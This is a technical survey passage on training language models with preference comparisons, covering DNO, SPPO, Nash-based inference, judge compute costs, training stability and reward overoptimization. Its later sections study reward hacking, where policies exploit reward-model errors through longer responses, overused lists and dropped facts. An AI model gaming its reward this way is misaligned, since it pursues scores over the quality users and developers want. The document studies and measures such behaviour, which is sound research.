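Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the practical version with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. For each prompt, the policy generated five responses and GPT-4o, acting as the teacher, generated a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6.

In each pair, the better response had to score at least 5, and the worse one at least 2 points lower. If the policy's response beat the teacher's, a 1-point difference was enough, to compensate for GPT-4o's tendency to favor its own answers. Each round also reused up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before that.

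The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as both opponent and judge, and average response lengths in characters. The public leaderboard uses a different opponent and judge, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

| Model | Llama win rate | Llama length | Mistral win rate | Mistral length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
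| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |
| DPO on existing data | 37.0% | 2,173 | 7.1% | 1,465 |

After three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter one, which reached 41.4%. The gains didn't depend entirely on ratings from GPT-4o. The smaller Llama model kept 62% of its gain with Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, and the Mistral model kept 82% with Mistral Large as the rater. However, Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the teacher's answers in those runs.

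All the results come from single runs in 2024. GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so part of the gain may come from sounding more like GPT-4o. The sharp rise in Mistral's response length is also a warning sign, even though the win rate adjusts for length.

The comparison with DPO on existing data changes several things at once, because that data contained older models' responses. Tsai and colleagues also trained Llama with SPPO and online DPO, but the resulting models scored 31.3% and 29.9%, below the untrained model. They draw no conclusions about either method from these runs because they tuned only the learning rate.

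### The teacher, fresh samples and the game

Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of DNO to see which ones mattered. These runs used Llama in a separate configuration.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, five samples per prompt | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher's answer always counted as better | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs in which the teacher's answer got the higher rating | 38.0% | 38.6% |
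| No old pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% |
| One sample per prompt | 44.9% | 39.7% |
| Three samples per prompt | 46.0% | 41.4% |
| Seven samples per prompt | 44.2% | 38.8% |

The length-controlled score fell by 6 to 10 points without the teacher's answers, without the old pairs, or without the pairs in which the policy's response was better. The run without old pairs started from a different checkpoint, and the matching run with old pairs scored 44.9%. Changing the number of samples moved the score by at most 2.1 points.

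In the run with one sample per prompt, every new pair compared the policy's response with the teacher's, so the policy never trained on pairs of its own samples. It still scored 44.9%, with about a tenth as many pairs as the full method. In the run without the teacher's answers, every pair compared the policy's own samples, and the score was 37.0%, only 5.3 points above the untrained model. These results suggest that the teacher contributed more than self-play did.

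That conclusion depends on the length adjustment. On raw win rate, the version without the teacher did slightly better than the one with a single sample. The full method also produced the longest responses in the table, averaging 5,324 characters. Tsai and colleagues did not check whether the adjustment works for responses that long.

Differences between runs are another reason for caution. Three sets of runs used the same 2-point rating margin but scored 37.7%, 43.9% and 45.3%. The lowest-scoring set used different training scripts and a limit on the number of updates, so the spread doesn't reflect random variation alone, but it is nearly as large as the effects of removing components. With the lowest-scoring set's setup, varying the margin from 1 to 5 points changed the score by at most 2.4 percentage points, even though the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815.

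None of these runs shows how much of the gain comes from fresh samples. Tsai and colleagues suggest training DPO on only the first round's pairs, with the same number of updates as the full method. If this matched three rounds of DNO, a strong teacher and one batch of samples would be enough to explain the gain.

### Comparisons with DPO under the same judge

Wu and colleagues tested the loss more directly. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 with SPPO, DPO and IPO, using the same prompts and the same small preference model, PairRM, without a teacher's answers. All three methods sampled new responses each round. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 17.1% before this training.

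| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

SPPO finished 6.2 points ahead of DPO, or 4.3 points ahead of DPO's best round. A DPO model that the company Snorkel AI had trained with the same preference model scored 26.4%, 2.1 points behind SPPO. SPPO also beat Snorkel's model on Arena-Hard (23.3 against 20.7), but the two were almost equal on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations (7.59 against 7.58).

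SPPO's search for an equilibrium probably doesn't explain why it won. Wu and colleagues note that repeating IPO on self-play data is also equivalent to solving the preference game, yet IPO did worse than DPO. Ahmed and colleagues also found that PairRM has few cycles to exploit. SPPO's separate targets for better and worse responses are a more likely explanation, or perhaps its hyperparameters suited the task better.

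IPO beat SPPO when PairRM judged the final policies, which Wu and colleagues attribute to PairRM's bias toward long responses. A method can therefore do better under the preference model used in training but worse under a stronger judge.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is also unclear. In their summarization experiment, Munos and colleagues trained the RLHF policy on a reward model and the self-play policies on a preference model, so the results don't isolate the effect of self-play.

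### Solving the game without training

A developer can also look for an equilibrium among a few responses when a user asks a question. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, sample N responses from an unchanged model and use a preference model to estimate the win probability for every pair. Their first method, Best-of-Nash, uses linear programming to find the equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over the N responses, and draws the answer from it.

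The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, runs optimistic updates on the N probabilities and returns their average over all steps. Averaging is impractical for trained policies but easy here, because each policy is a list of N numbers. The average-policy guarantee therefore applies to the game among the sampled responses.

Extending that guarantee to every response the model could write is much harder. Hosseini and colleagues prove a bound for both methods that requires more samples as the least likely response gets rarer. If the preference model's typical error is 0.01, 64 samples are enough only when there are at most three possible responses.

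In tests with 64 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each answer with a reference answer. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

| Dataset | One sample | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

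The last column shows the results of picking the response with the highest average win rate against the others (its Borda score). This did almost as well as solving the game, and the differences are small given only 100 prompts per dataset. In 73.8% of the sampled groups, that response also beat every other response individually, so the equilibrium selected it too. Most of the improvement therefore comes from sampling many responses and comparing them.

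Hosseini and colleagues also compared their methods, Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent, with Nash-MD training, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the same preference model. The untrained model scored 34.2%, and the model trained for only one epoch scored 41.5%. Best-of-Nash scored 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0%, but both needed 64 samples and 2,016 pairwise comparisons per prompt, while the trained model wrote a single answer.

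Picking the best of several responses is limited to what the model already produces, so training may still help. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the Mistral model scored 17.1% on AlpacaEval 2 before SPPO training, and 22.5% when PairRM picked the best of 16 responses. After training, it scored 28.5% with a single response and 32.1% with the best of 16.

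## Compute cost and training stability compared with scalar PPO and DPO

Many of the gains from comparing responses came with extra computation. Scoring responses is a small part of the computation in a training step with a scalar reward model, but with a pairwise judge it can take more than generating the responses and updating the policy combined.

### The budget for one prompt

The table gives the cost of one training step for one prompt with eight responses (K = 8). Calls in the same round can run in parallel.

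| Method | Models in memory | Responses generated | Reward-model calls | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing pairs | Policy, reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, scalar reward | Policy, reference, critic, reward model | 8 | K = 8 | 1 |
| GRPO or RLOO, scalar reward | Policy, reference, reward model | 8 | K = 8 | 1 |
| Ensemble of M = 5 | Policy, reference, 5 reward models | 8 | MK = 40 | 1 |
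| Quantile head or Bayesian last layer | Policy, reference, reward model | 8 | K = 8 | 1 |
| User-conditioned, one user per group | Policy, reference, reward model, sometimes a user encoder | 8 | K = 8 | 1 |
| n = 4 frozen anchors | Policy, reference, judge | 8, plus 4 anchors generated once | nK = 32, or 64 in both orders | 1 |
| All pairs | Policy, reference, judge | 8 | K(K − 1)/2 = 28, or 56 in both orders | 1 |
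| Knockout tournament | Policy, reference, judge | 8 | K − 1 = 7, or 14 in both orders | log₂ K = 3 |
| Self-play, separate opponent | Policy, reference, opponent, judge | 16 | K = 8, or 16 in both orders | 1 |

PPO often samples only one response per prompt, but the table assumes eight to make the rows comparable. If the policy doesn't receive the user context and ten users score every response, the user-conditioned count rises to 80 scores per prompt. Self-play against the current policy can use the group's own samples as opponents, so it takes the same compute as comparing all pairs. Nash-MD doesn't need a separate opponent model, but both the policy and the reference policy must run for every token of the opponent's response.

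Memory use depends more on how many models are trained than on how many are loaded. In a common setup, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, while a frozen model takes 2. If every model has 8 billion parameters, then before counting activations, GRPO needs about 160 GB with one reward model and 224 GB with an ensemble of five. PPO with one reward model needs about 288 GB because it also trains a critic, which takes twice as much memory as the ensemble's four extra reward models. Adding a quantile head or a Bayesian last layer to a scalar reward model takes almost no extra memory or compute.

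Majority voting multiplies the number of calls by the number of votes, so with eight votes, comparing all pairs takes 224 calls instead of 28. In RRC, Wang and colleagues obtained their best AlpacaEval 2 result with eight anchors and eight votes, which took 512 calls per prompt.

A call to a judge that generates written reasoning also takes far more compute than a call to a scalar model. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 600. A scalar model processes 800 tokens per response. A pairwise judge processes 1,400 tokens and might generate 1,000 more, one at a time, which uses the hardware much less efficiently than processing input. Comparing every pair of eight responses in both orders takes 56 calls, so the judge would generate 56,000 tokens, while the responses themselves contain only 4,800. The judge may also be a very large model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report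 on a language model, describes training with a 235-billion-parameter judge.

### Making fewer comparisons

Comparing all pairs of m responses takes m(m − 1)/2 calls, so doubling the group roughly quadruples that number. Wang and colleagues label this O(m log m) but also, correctly, call it quadratic. A sorting algorithm can rank m responses with about m log m comparisons, but it assumes that the preferences contain no cycles, and their method compares every pair.

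Comparing m responses with n anchors takes m × n calls, which is fewer than comparing every pair of responses only when n is below (m − 1)/2. With eight responses, anchors save calls only if there are three or fewer. The paper presents anchors as the option that needs fewer calls, but with the eight anchors it used, this is true only for groups of at least 18 responses.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* used groups of 16 responses. Comparing every pair in a group would take 120 judge calls. The paper instead arranged the responses in a ring and compared each with the next, which takes 16 calls. But each response is then compared with only two others, so even with a perfect judge and a random ring, the eighth-best response has a 27% chance of winning both comparisons and a 20% chance of losing both. The judge also gives each response a helpfulness score, which carries more information than a win or a loss.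 *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar recipe but went back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes another design, which picks one response at random and compares it with each of the others in both orders. This takes 2(K − 1) calls for a group of K responses, or 14 for a group of eight. The chosen response is a reference point of about the right strength, but all the rewards depend on it.

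A knockout tournament needs even fewer calls, but its rounds must run one after another, and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) gives the number of rounds as about log n for n responses. In the training runs by Yang and colleagues, tournaments were still no slower than comparing all pairs.

A developer with a fixed number of calls must also choose between comparing each response with more of the other responses and comparing each pair in both orders. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) describes both options for evaluation. With 28 calls and eight responses, a developer can compare every pair once or half the pairs in both orders.

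### Preference embeddings

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid pairwise calls by processing each response once. Their General Preference Model (GPM) turns a response into a vector instead of a number. In two dimensions, responses y and y′ with vectors (a, b) and (a′, b′) get the score

s(y beats y′) = ab′ − ba′,

and the win probability is σ(s). Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1 and there is no order bias to correct. If b is the same positive constant for every response, the score becomes b(a − a′), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

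The vectors can also represent cycles. GPM gives them length 1, so in two dimensions they lie on a circle, and the score is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. GPM also multiplies the score by a scale that depends on the prompt. With a scale of 1.6, each of these wins has probability 0.8, which is the cycle that no scalar reward could represent. With more dimensions, the model adds up several such scores.

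Scoring a group of eight responses takes eight passes through the language model, and computing the 28 pairwise scores from the resulting vectors takes almost no extra compute. But the model never processes two responses together, so it can't check one against the other or reason about their differences.

On four datasets of artificial cycles, GPM predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got 50% to 63% right. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same dataset, so the result shows that GPM can represent cycles, not that it can predict them for new responses. On RewardBench, GPM raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2B model and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8B model.

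Training results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with SPPO and with GPO, their variant of SPPO that replaces the win rate with the average score s. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates after three rounds.

| Method, size of reward model | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Raw, Bradley-Terry | Raw, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
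| SPPO, 2 billion | 40.0% | 36.1% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 42.6% | 39.5% | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| GPO, 2 billion | 42.2% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| GPO, 8 billion | 40.4% | 39.0% | 38.6% | 41.5% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the raw win rates, which GPM improved in all four cases. But its policies wrote responses 17% to 65% longer, and their length-controlled win rates were lower in all four. GPM represents cyclic preferences with little compute, but these results don't show that it trains a better policy than a scalar model with the same compute. The results also include no comparison with the pairwise judges GPM could replace.

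### Training a pointwise judge on comparisons

A developer can also train a judge on comparisons but have it score one response at a time. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, do this with reinforcement learning. For each pair in the preference data, the judge writes several critiques of each response, and each critique ends with a score from 0 to 10. A score for the preferred response earns +1 if it is above the rejected response's average score and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the preferred response's average. (For strong preferences, scores must also clear a margin.)

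Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, which average 6.5, and the rejected one gets 7, 5, 5 and 3, which average 5. Training then discourages the critique that gave the preferred response a 5 and the one that gave the rejected response a 7.

The table compares a 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge with J1, the most accurate pairwise judge for which Song and colleagues list an overall average. Accuracy is the average over four benchmarks.

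| Judge | Accuracy | Calls for 8 responses |
|---|---|---|
| IRPM, one score per response | 77.2% | 8 |
| IRPM, average of two scores | 79.6% | 16 |
| IRPM, average of eight scores | 81.3% | 64 |
| J1, all pairs | 81.8% | 28, or 56 in both orders |

IRPM nearly matches J1 when it averages eight scores per response, but for small groups this takes more calls than comparing all pairs. Averaging two scores looks like a better compromise for these groups, and it also cuts the share of exact ties from 8.2% to 2.3%. For a group of 32, eight scores per response would take 256 calls, compared with 496 for all pairs in one order.

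Judges trained on the same preference data allow a fairer comparison. Average accuracy over two benchmarks was 71.6% for a 32-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, 77.2% for IRPM at the same size, and 78.9% for a 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge. IRPM closed most of the gap between the other two with less than half the pairwise judge's parameters.

Song and colleagues then used IRPM to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with a scalar model or the pairwise judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*. They count 8 judge calls per prompt for IRPM and 32 for the pairwise judge, which compared each response with four others. If each comparison counted for both responses, the pairwise judge would need only 16 calls, and IRPM's saving would be twofold instead of fourfold.

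Pointwise judging with a single overall score also failed on the research reports. When Yang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf judge to score each response this way, the policy's benchmark score rose from 32.1 to 38.6 after one epoch and fell back to 32.1 after two. Training with comparisons of all pairs of responses reached 50.6. GDPO, a GRPO variant that used a separate score for each rubric item, reached 50.7, so the problem seems to be the single overall score rather than the lack of comparisons.

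### How often to refresh the samples

DPO on existing pairs uses the least compute of the methods in the budget table because it generates no responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much this saving reduces quality. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. A program checked answers to math problems, and a scalar reward model scored answers to chat prompts.

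| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

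GPT-4 judged the results in the AlpacaEval 2 column, and GPT-4o judged those in the Arena-Hard column. Offline DPO was clearly behind, but refreshing the samples every five updates worked nearly as well as refreshing them after each one. Refreshing every ten updates did well on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 7 points on Arena-Hard. GRPO had the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score of the methods with refreshed samples and the highest Arena-Hard score, so neither the DPO loss nor the GRPO loss has a clear advantage.

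Math training worked with an interval of 100 updates, but chat training was too unstable at that interval. This may be partly because the chat dataset had only 1,000 prompts. Each update used 32, so the policy would have gone through the dataset about three times before training on fresh responses.

Refreshing the generator's weights less often lets it run in parallel with training. At a refresh interval of ten, it can generate responses to 320 chat prompts without waiting for new weights. Lanchantin and colleagues note that the time saved depends on the implementation. DPO's update also uses less memory because it trains on two responses per prompt instead of the whole group. Using every pair of correct and incorrect answers made no substantial difference on math, and increasing GRPO's group from 8 to 12 didn't help either.

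These intervals may be too long for self-play, where the labels go out of date along with the samples. The reward in this experiment was fixed, so an old response kept its score.

### Where instability comes from

PPO's critic learns while the policy changes, and its errors go directly into the advantages. This is a bigger risk when the reward also depends on an anchor. RLOO and GRPO avoid this problem because they have no critic, but GRPO has a weaker justification for reusing old samples. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that PPO's proof relies on an advantage for each token, while GRPO gives the whole response one advantage. They therefore ran GRPO only on fresh samples, which requires more generation per update.

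When the opponents change during training, the reward drifts, which is mainly a problem for PPO. These changes also obscure both progress and failures in the training reward. Yang and colleagues used that reward only to check that the reward calculation was working, and measured progress with separate evaluations.

Some groups of responses provide no training signal. If every answer to a math problem is right or every answer is wrong, DPO has no pair to train on and GRPO's advantages are all zero. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, this removed roughly half of the math prompts from each batch. A group also provides no signal when all its responses beat a weak anchor. Comparing every pair in a group of eight can't produce a complete tie, because 28 wins don't divide equally among eight responses. But if the responses are equally good, the differences in reward are just judge noise.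 CVaR training also gets little signal from each batch, because it uses only the worst few responses.

DPO is simpler than PPO but can still be sensitive to its settings. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, and they reduced this by raising ε in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus ε. If that size is steady at 10⁻⁵, the update is nearly full size at ε = 10⁻⁸ but only 9% of full size at ε = 10⁻⁴. A larger ε therefore keeps tiny, noisy gradients from moving the policy much, but it also slows convergence unless the developer raises the learning rate.

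With a fixed reference policy, online DPO on math was more likely to collapse to very short responses. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect this happened because short answers were more often correct at the start. Updating the reference along with the generator kept training stable, even though it allows the policy to move further overall. Updating didn't prevent the policy's next-token probabilities from concentrating on fewer tokens, and penalizing that concentration didn't reliably help.

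The choice of reward can also destabilize a judge's training. When Song and colleagues rewarded their judge with the estimated win probability instead of +1 or −1, its scores spread further apart until training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the incentive to keep widening the score gap between preferred and rejected responses, which GRPO's normalization reinforced.

### Which comparisons used equal compute

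Most experiments match the number of updates or responses, not the total computation.

| Experiment | Held equal | Not equal |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main results | Policy, training prompts, group size | 8 calls for the scalar model, up to 512 for RRC |
| Wang and colleagues, test against the greedy-answer reward | Judge calls | Number and source of anchors |
| Yang and colleagues, tournaments against all pairs | Responses, updates, judge | Judge calls, except with four tournaments |
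| Zhang and colleagues, GPM against Bradley-Terry | Passes per response, rounds of training | Length of the responses |
| Song and colleagues, policy training | Starting model, training data | 8 calls for IRPM, 32 for the pairwise judge |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO and GRPO | Starting model, reward | Amount of generation, responses used per update |
| Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD against RLHF | Starting model, 10,000 updates | Opponent's responses, KL weights |

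Unequal compute is less of a problem when the method that used less compute performs better, as IRPM did, than it is for RRC's gains over the scalar model. The test with equal judge calls covers only the greedy-answer reward, so it doesn't show what a scalar run could achieve with the same total compute.

The difference in compute can be large even if the judge is no bigger than the policy. Assuming the token counts above and a backward pass that takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, one GRPO step in which the judge compares all pairs in both orders takes about as much arithmetic as four steps with a scalar reward model. A test at equal compute would give the scalar run those extra steps or a larger reward model.

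## Detecting and limiting overoptimization

Extra training steps and judge calls also give a policy more chances to exploit errors in its reward. A method that leads after 1,000 updates may be behind after 3,000, so a fair comparison needs the whole training curve. To produce this curve in the gold-reward test, the developer scores the policy's responses at regular intervals with both the proxy and the gold model, then plots both scores against the policy's KL distance from its starting point. The peak of the gold curve shows how far the developer could safely have optimized.

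The test also works for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL distance is usually taken to be log n − (n − 1)/n, so 16 samples correspond to about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

### Gold reward under PPO and best-of-n

In their experiments with a 6-billion-parameter gold model, Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold curves. With d for the square root of the KL distance, the gain in gold reward was

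best-of-n: d(a − b d)

PPO: d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b quadruples the KL distance at the peak. The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats of KL), then checked it at 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it also overoptimized at larger distances. KL distance is therefore a poor way to compare methods. A policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, which raises the distance without any optimization. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made the two methods look more alike. This doesn't work for win rates within a group, which average ½ however good the policy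 is, so a developer would need to use the win rate against a frozen opponent instead.

A KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much like stopping the run, but didn't improve it at a given KL distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. Larger policies gained less from optimization but reached their peak gold reward at almost the same distance.

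Part of the gap between proxy and gold is plain selection. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. A response that scores one point above average on the proxy is then, on average, only

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points above average on the gold reward. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is noise. But the gold reward would still never fall under this model, so the decline that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause, such as errors that grow as responses become less familiar.

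### DPO overoptimizes too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results follow a similar pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

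As the KL distance grew, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest one trained with IPO hardly did. The PPO formula fit these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the good fit is weak evidence of a common mechanism.

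Neither the training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs was a useful guide to the policy's quality. A developer who picks a DPO checkpoint by validation loss may therefore pick one from well after the policy's quality peaked. Penalizing length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model test in 2026 to see how the peak depends on the number of comparisons M. In their theory, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation s, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p.

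Two limits apply to the expected gain. First, a policy within KL distance K of a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards satisfies

gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2 for every t > 0.

Choosing t = √(2K)/s makes the right side as small as possible and gives s√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about any others, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about s√(2 log N). Together,

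gain ≤ s√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Once K passes roughly log(pM), increasing K further can't raise this ceiling. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling set by the data by about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy, using up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell which fits better. With the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the labels had no noise.

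Aouad and colleagues also reweighted existing samples to imitate the optimal KL-regularized policy and got similar results. They trained no policies and used no human labels. PPO uses KL distance much less efficiently than best-of-n, so log(pM) can't be used directly as the KL limit for a PPO run.

### What ensembles fix

Two studies from 2023 tested whether an ensemble of reward models delays the peak, with rather different conclusions.

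| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | 7-billion-parameter gold model | Human raters, for two of three tasks |
| Ensemble | Five models with the same pre-training | Five models with the same or different pre-training |
| Evaluator | The gold model | A larger reward model, and PaLM 2 as a judge |
| Conclusion | Cautious scoring plus a small KL penalty prevents overoptimization | Ensembles help, but all members can share an error |

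In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They compared three ways of combining the proxies' scores into a reward for a 1.4-billion-parameter policy: the mean, the minimum, and the mean with a variance penalty.

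In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, or 75% with noisy labels. Scoring responses by the ensemble's minimum reward, or by its mean reward minus a variance penalty, showed no overoptimization at up to 12,500 samples. Scoring by the mean alone did lead to overoptimization when labels were noisy, because one member that badly overrates a response can still raise the average.

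Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it, with no noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Ensembles of four and five members worked about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three.

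Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pre-trained five T5 language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but gave conflicting scores to the responses that optimization favored. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pre-training seeds picked different ones more than half the time.

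Reward models that shared pre-training also shared more errors. For summaries chosen by best-of-n with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate over the untrained policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pre-training, and 90% with an ensemble whose members didn't. During reinforcement learning, the larger evaluator's score sometimes fell even as the training objective improved. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members had different pre-training.

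Even those ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but the trained policy used lists in roughly half of its own. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and dropped numbers. All the members scored responses with these changes higher, so a penalty for disagreement between members could not prevent them.

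This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Random label noise and random seeds produce errors that differ between members, while a slight human preference for longer summaries pushes every member in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the minimum performed worse overall than the other rules. Hahami and colleagues attribute such results to the minimum discarding all but the lowest score.

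Ensembles that use less memory and compute may make shared errors more common. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for lighter estimates of uncertainty because of the memory and compute that ensembles require. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), an ensemble can save memory by putting several output layers on one shared model, but giving each member its own small set of parameter adjustments resisted reward hacking better. That fits the evidence on pre-training, since members that share most of their parameters have fewer ways to produce different scores.

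### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Another approach penalizes unusual responses, whether or not the reward models disagree about them. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compress each prompt-response pair into a vector h before computing the reward. Training keeps as much information in h as possible about which response people prefer, and as little as possible about everything else. This information bottleneck is meant to remove irrelevant features such as length.

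Miao and colleagues then compare the policy's responses with those of the fine-tuned model from which training started. If the fine-tuned model's vectors have mean m and covariance matrix C, the squared distance of a response is

D² = (h − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − m).

With a one-dimensional h, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Responses that exploited the reward model tended to have large distances, so the method subtracts a penalty for distance during training. This penalty restricts wording less than a KL penalty does, because two differently worded responses can have similar vectors.

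The distance can also help detect overoptimization. If the fine-tuned model's vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, and Miao and colleagues flag any response whose distance is so large that it would occur less than 1% of the time under that distribution. About 1% of the fine-tuned model's own responses should then be flagged, and a rising share of flagged responses during training is a warning sign.

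Penalizing the policy's distance from its starting point could catch some errors that an ensemble misses. A policy that starts writing lists everywhere may move far from that point even if every reward model scores its responses highly. But distance doesn't measure quality, so the penalty also discourages responses that are new and better. And if the bottleneck removes information about length, as intended, distances between its vectors can't show that responses are getting longer.

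Miao and colleagues found the link between distance and exploitation across four language models and 15 datasets, but they relied partly on GPT-4 to classify responses as exploitation. They report that the bottleneck improved win rates, as judged by GPT-4, over a standard reward model, and that the distance penalty improved them further.

### Does a bounded reward resist exploitation?

Xu and colleagues claim that Pairwise-RL can train at a large KL distance without reward hacking, because a win probability can't rise above 1. A scalar reward model can provide the same bound. For example, Preference As Reward, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the logistic function to a response's reward minus the reward of a reference response.

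Suppose one in a million responses from the reference policy contains a flaw that raises its score by 20, while all the others score the same as the anchor. Without the bound, using the raw reward and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e^20 and produces one 99.8% of the time.

For a fair comparison, small differences in quality should have the same effect as before. The bounded reward therefore needs β = 0.25, because the logistic curve has a slope of ¼ near the anchor. The flawed response gets a reward of 1, compared with 0.5 at the anchor, so its odds rise only by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and the policy produces it about seven times in a million.

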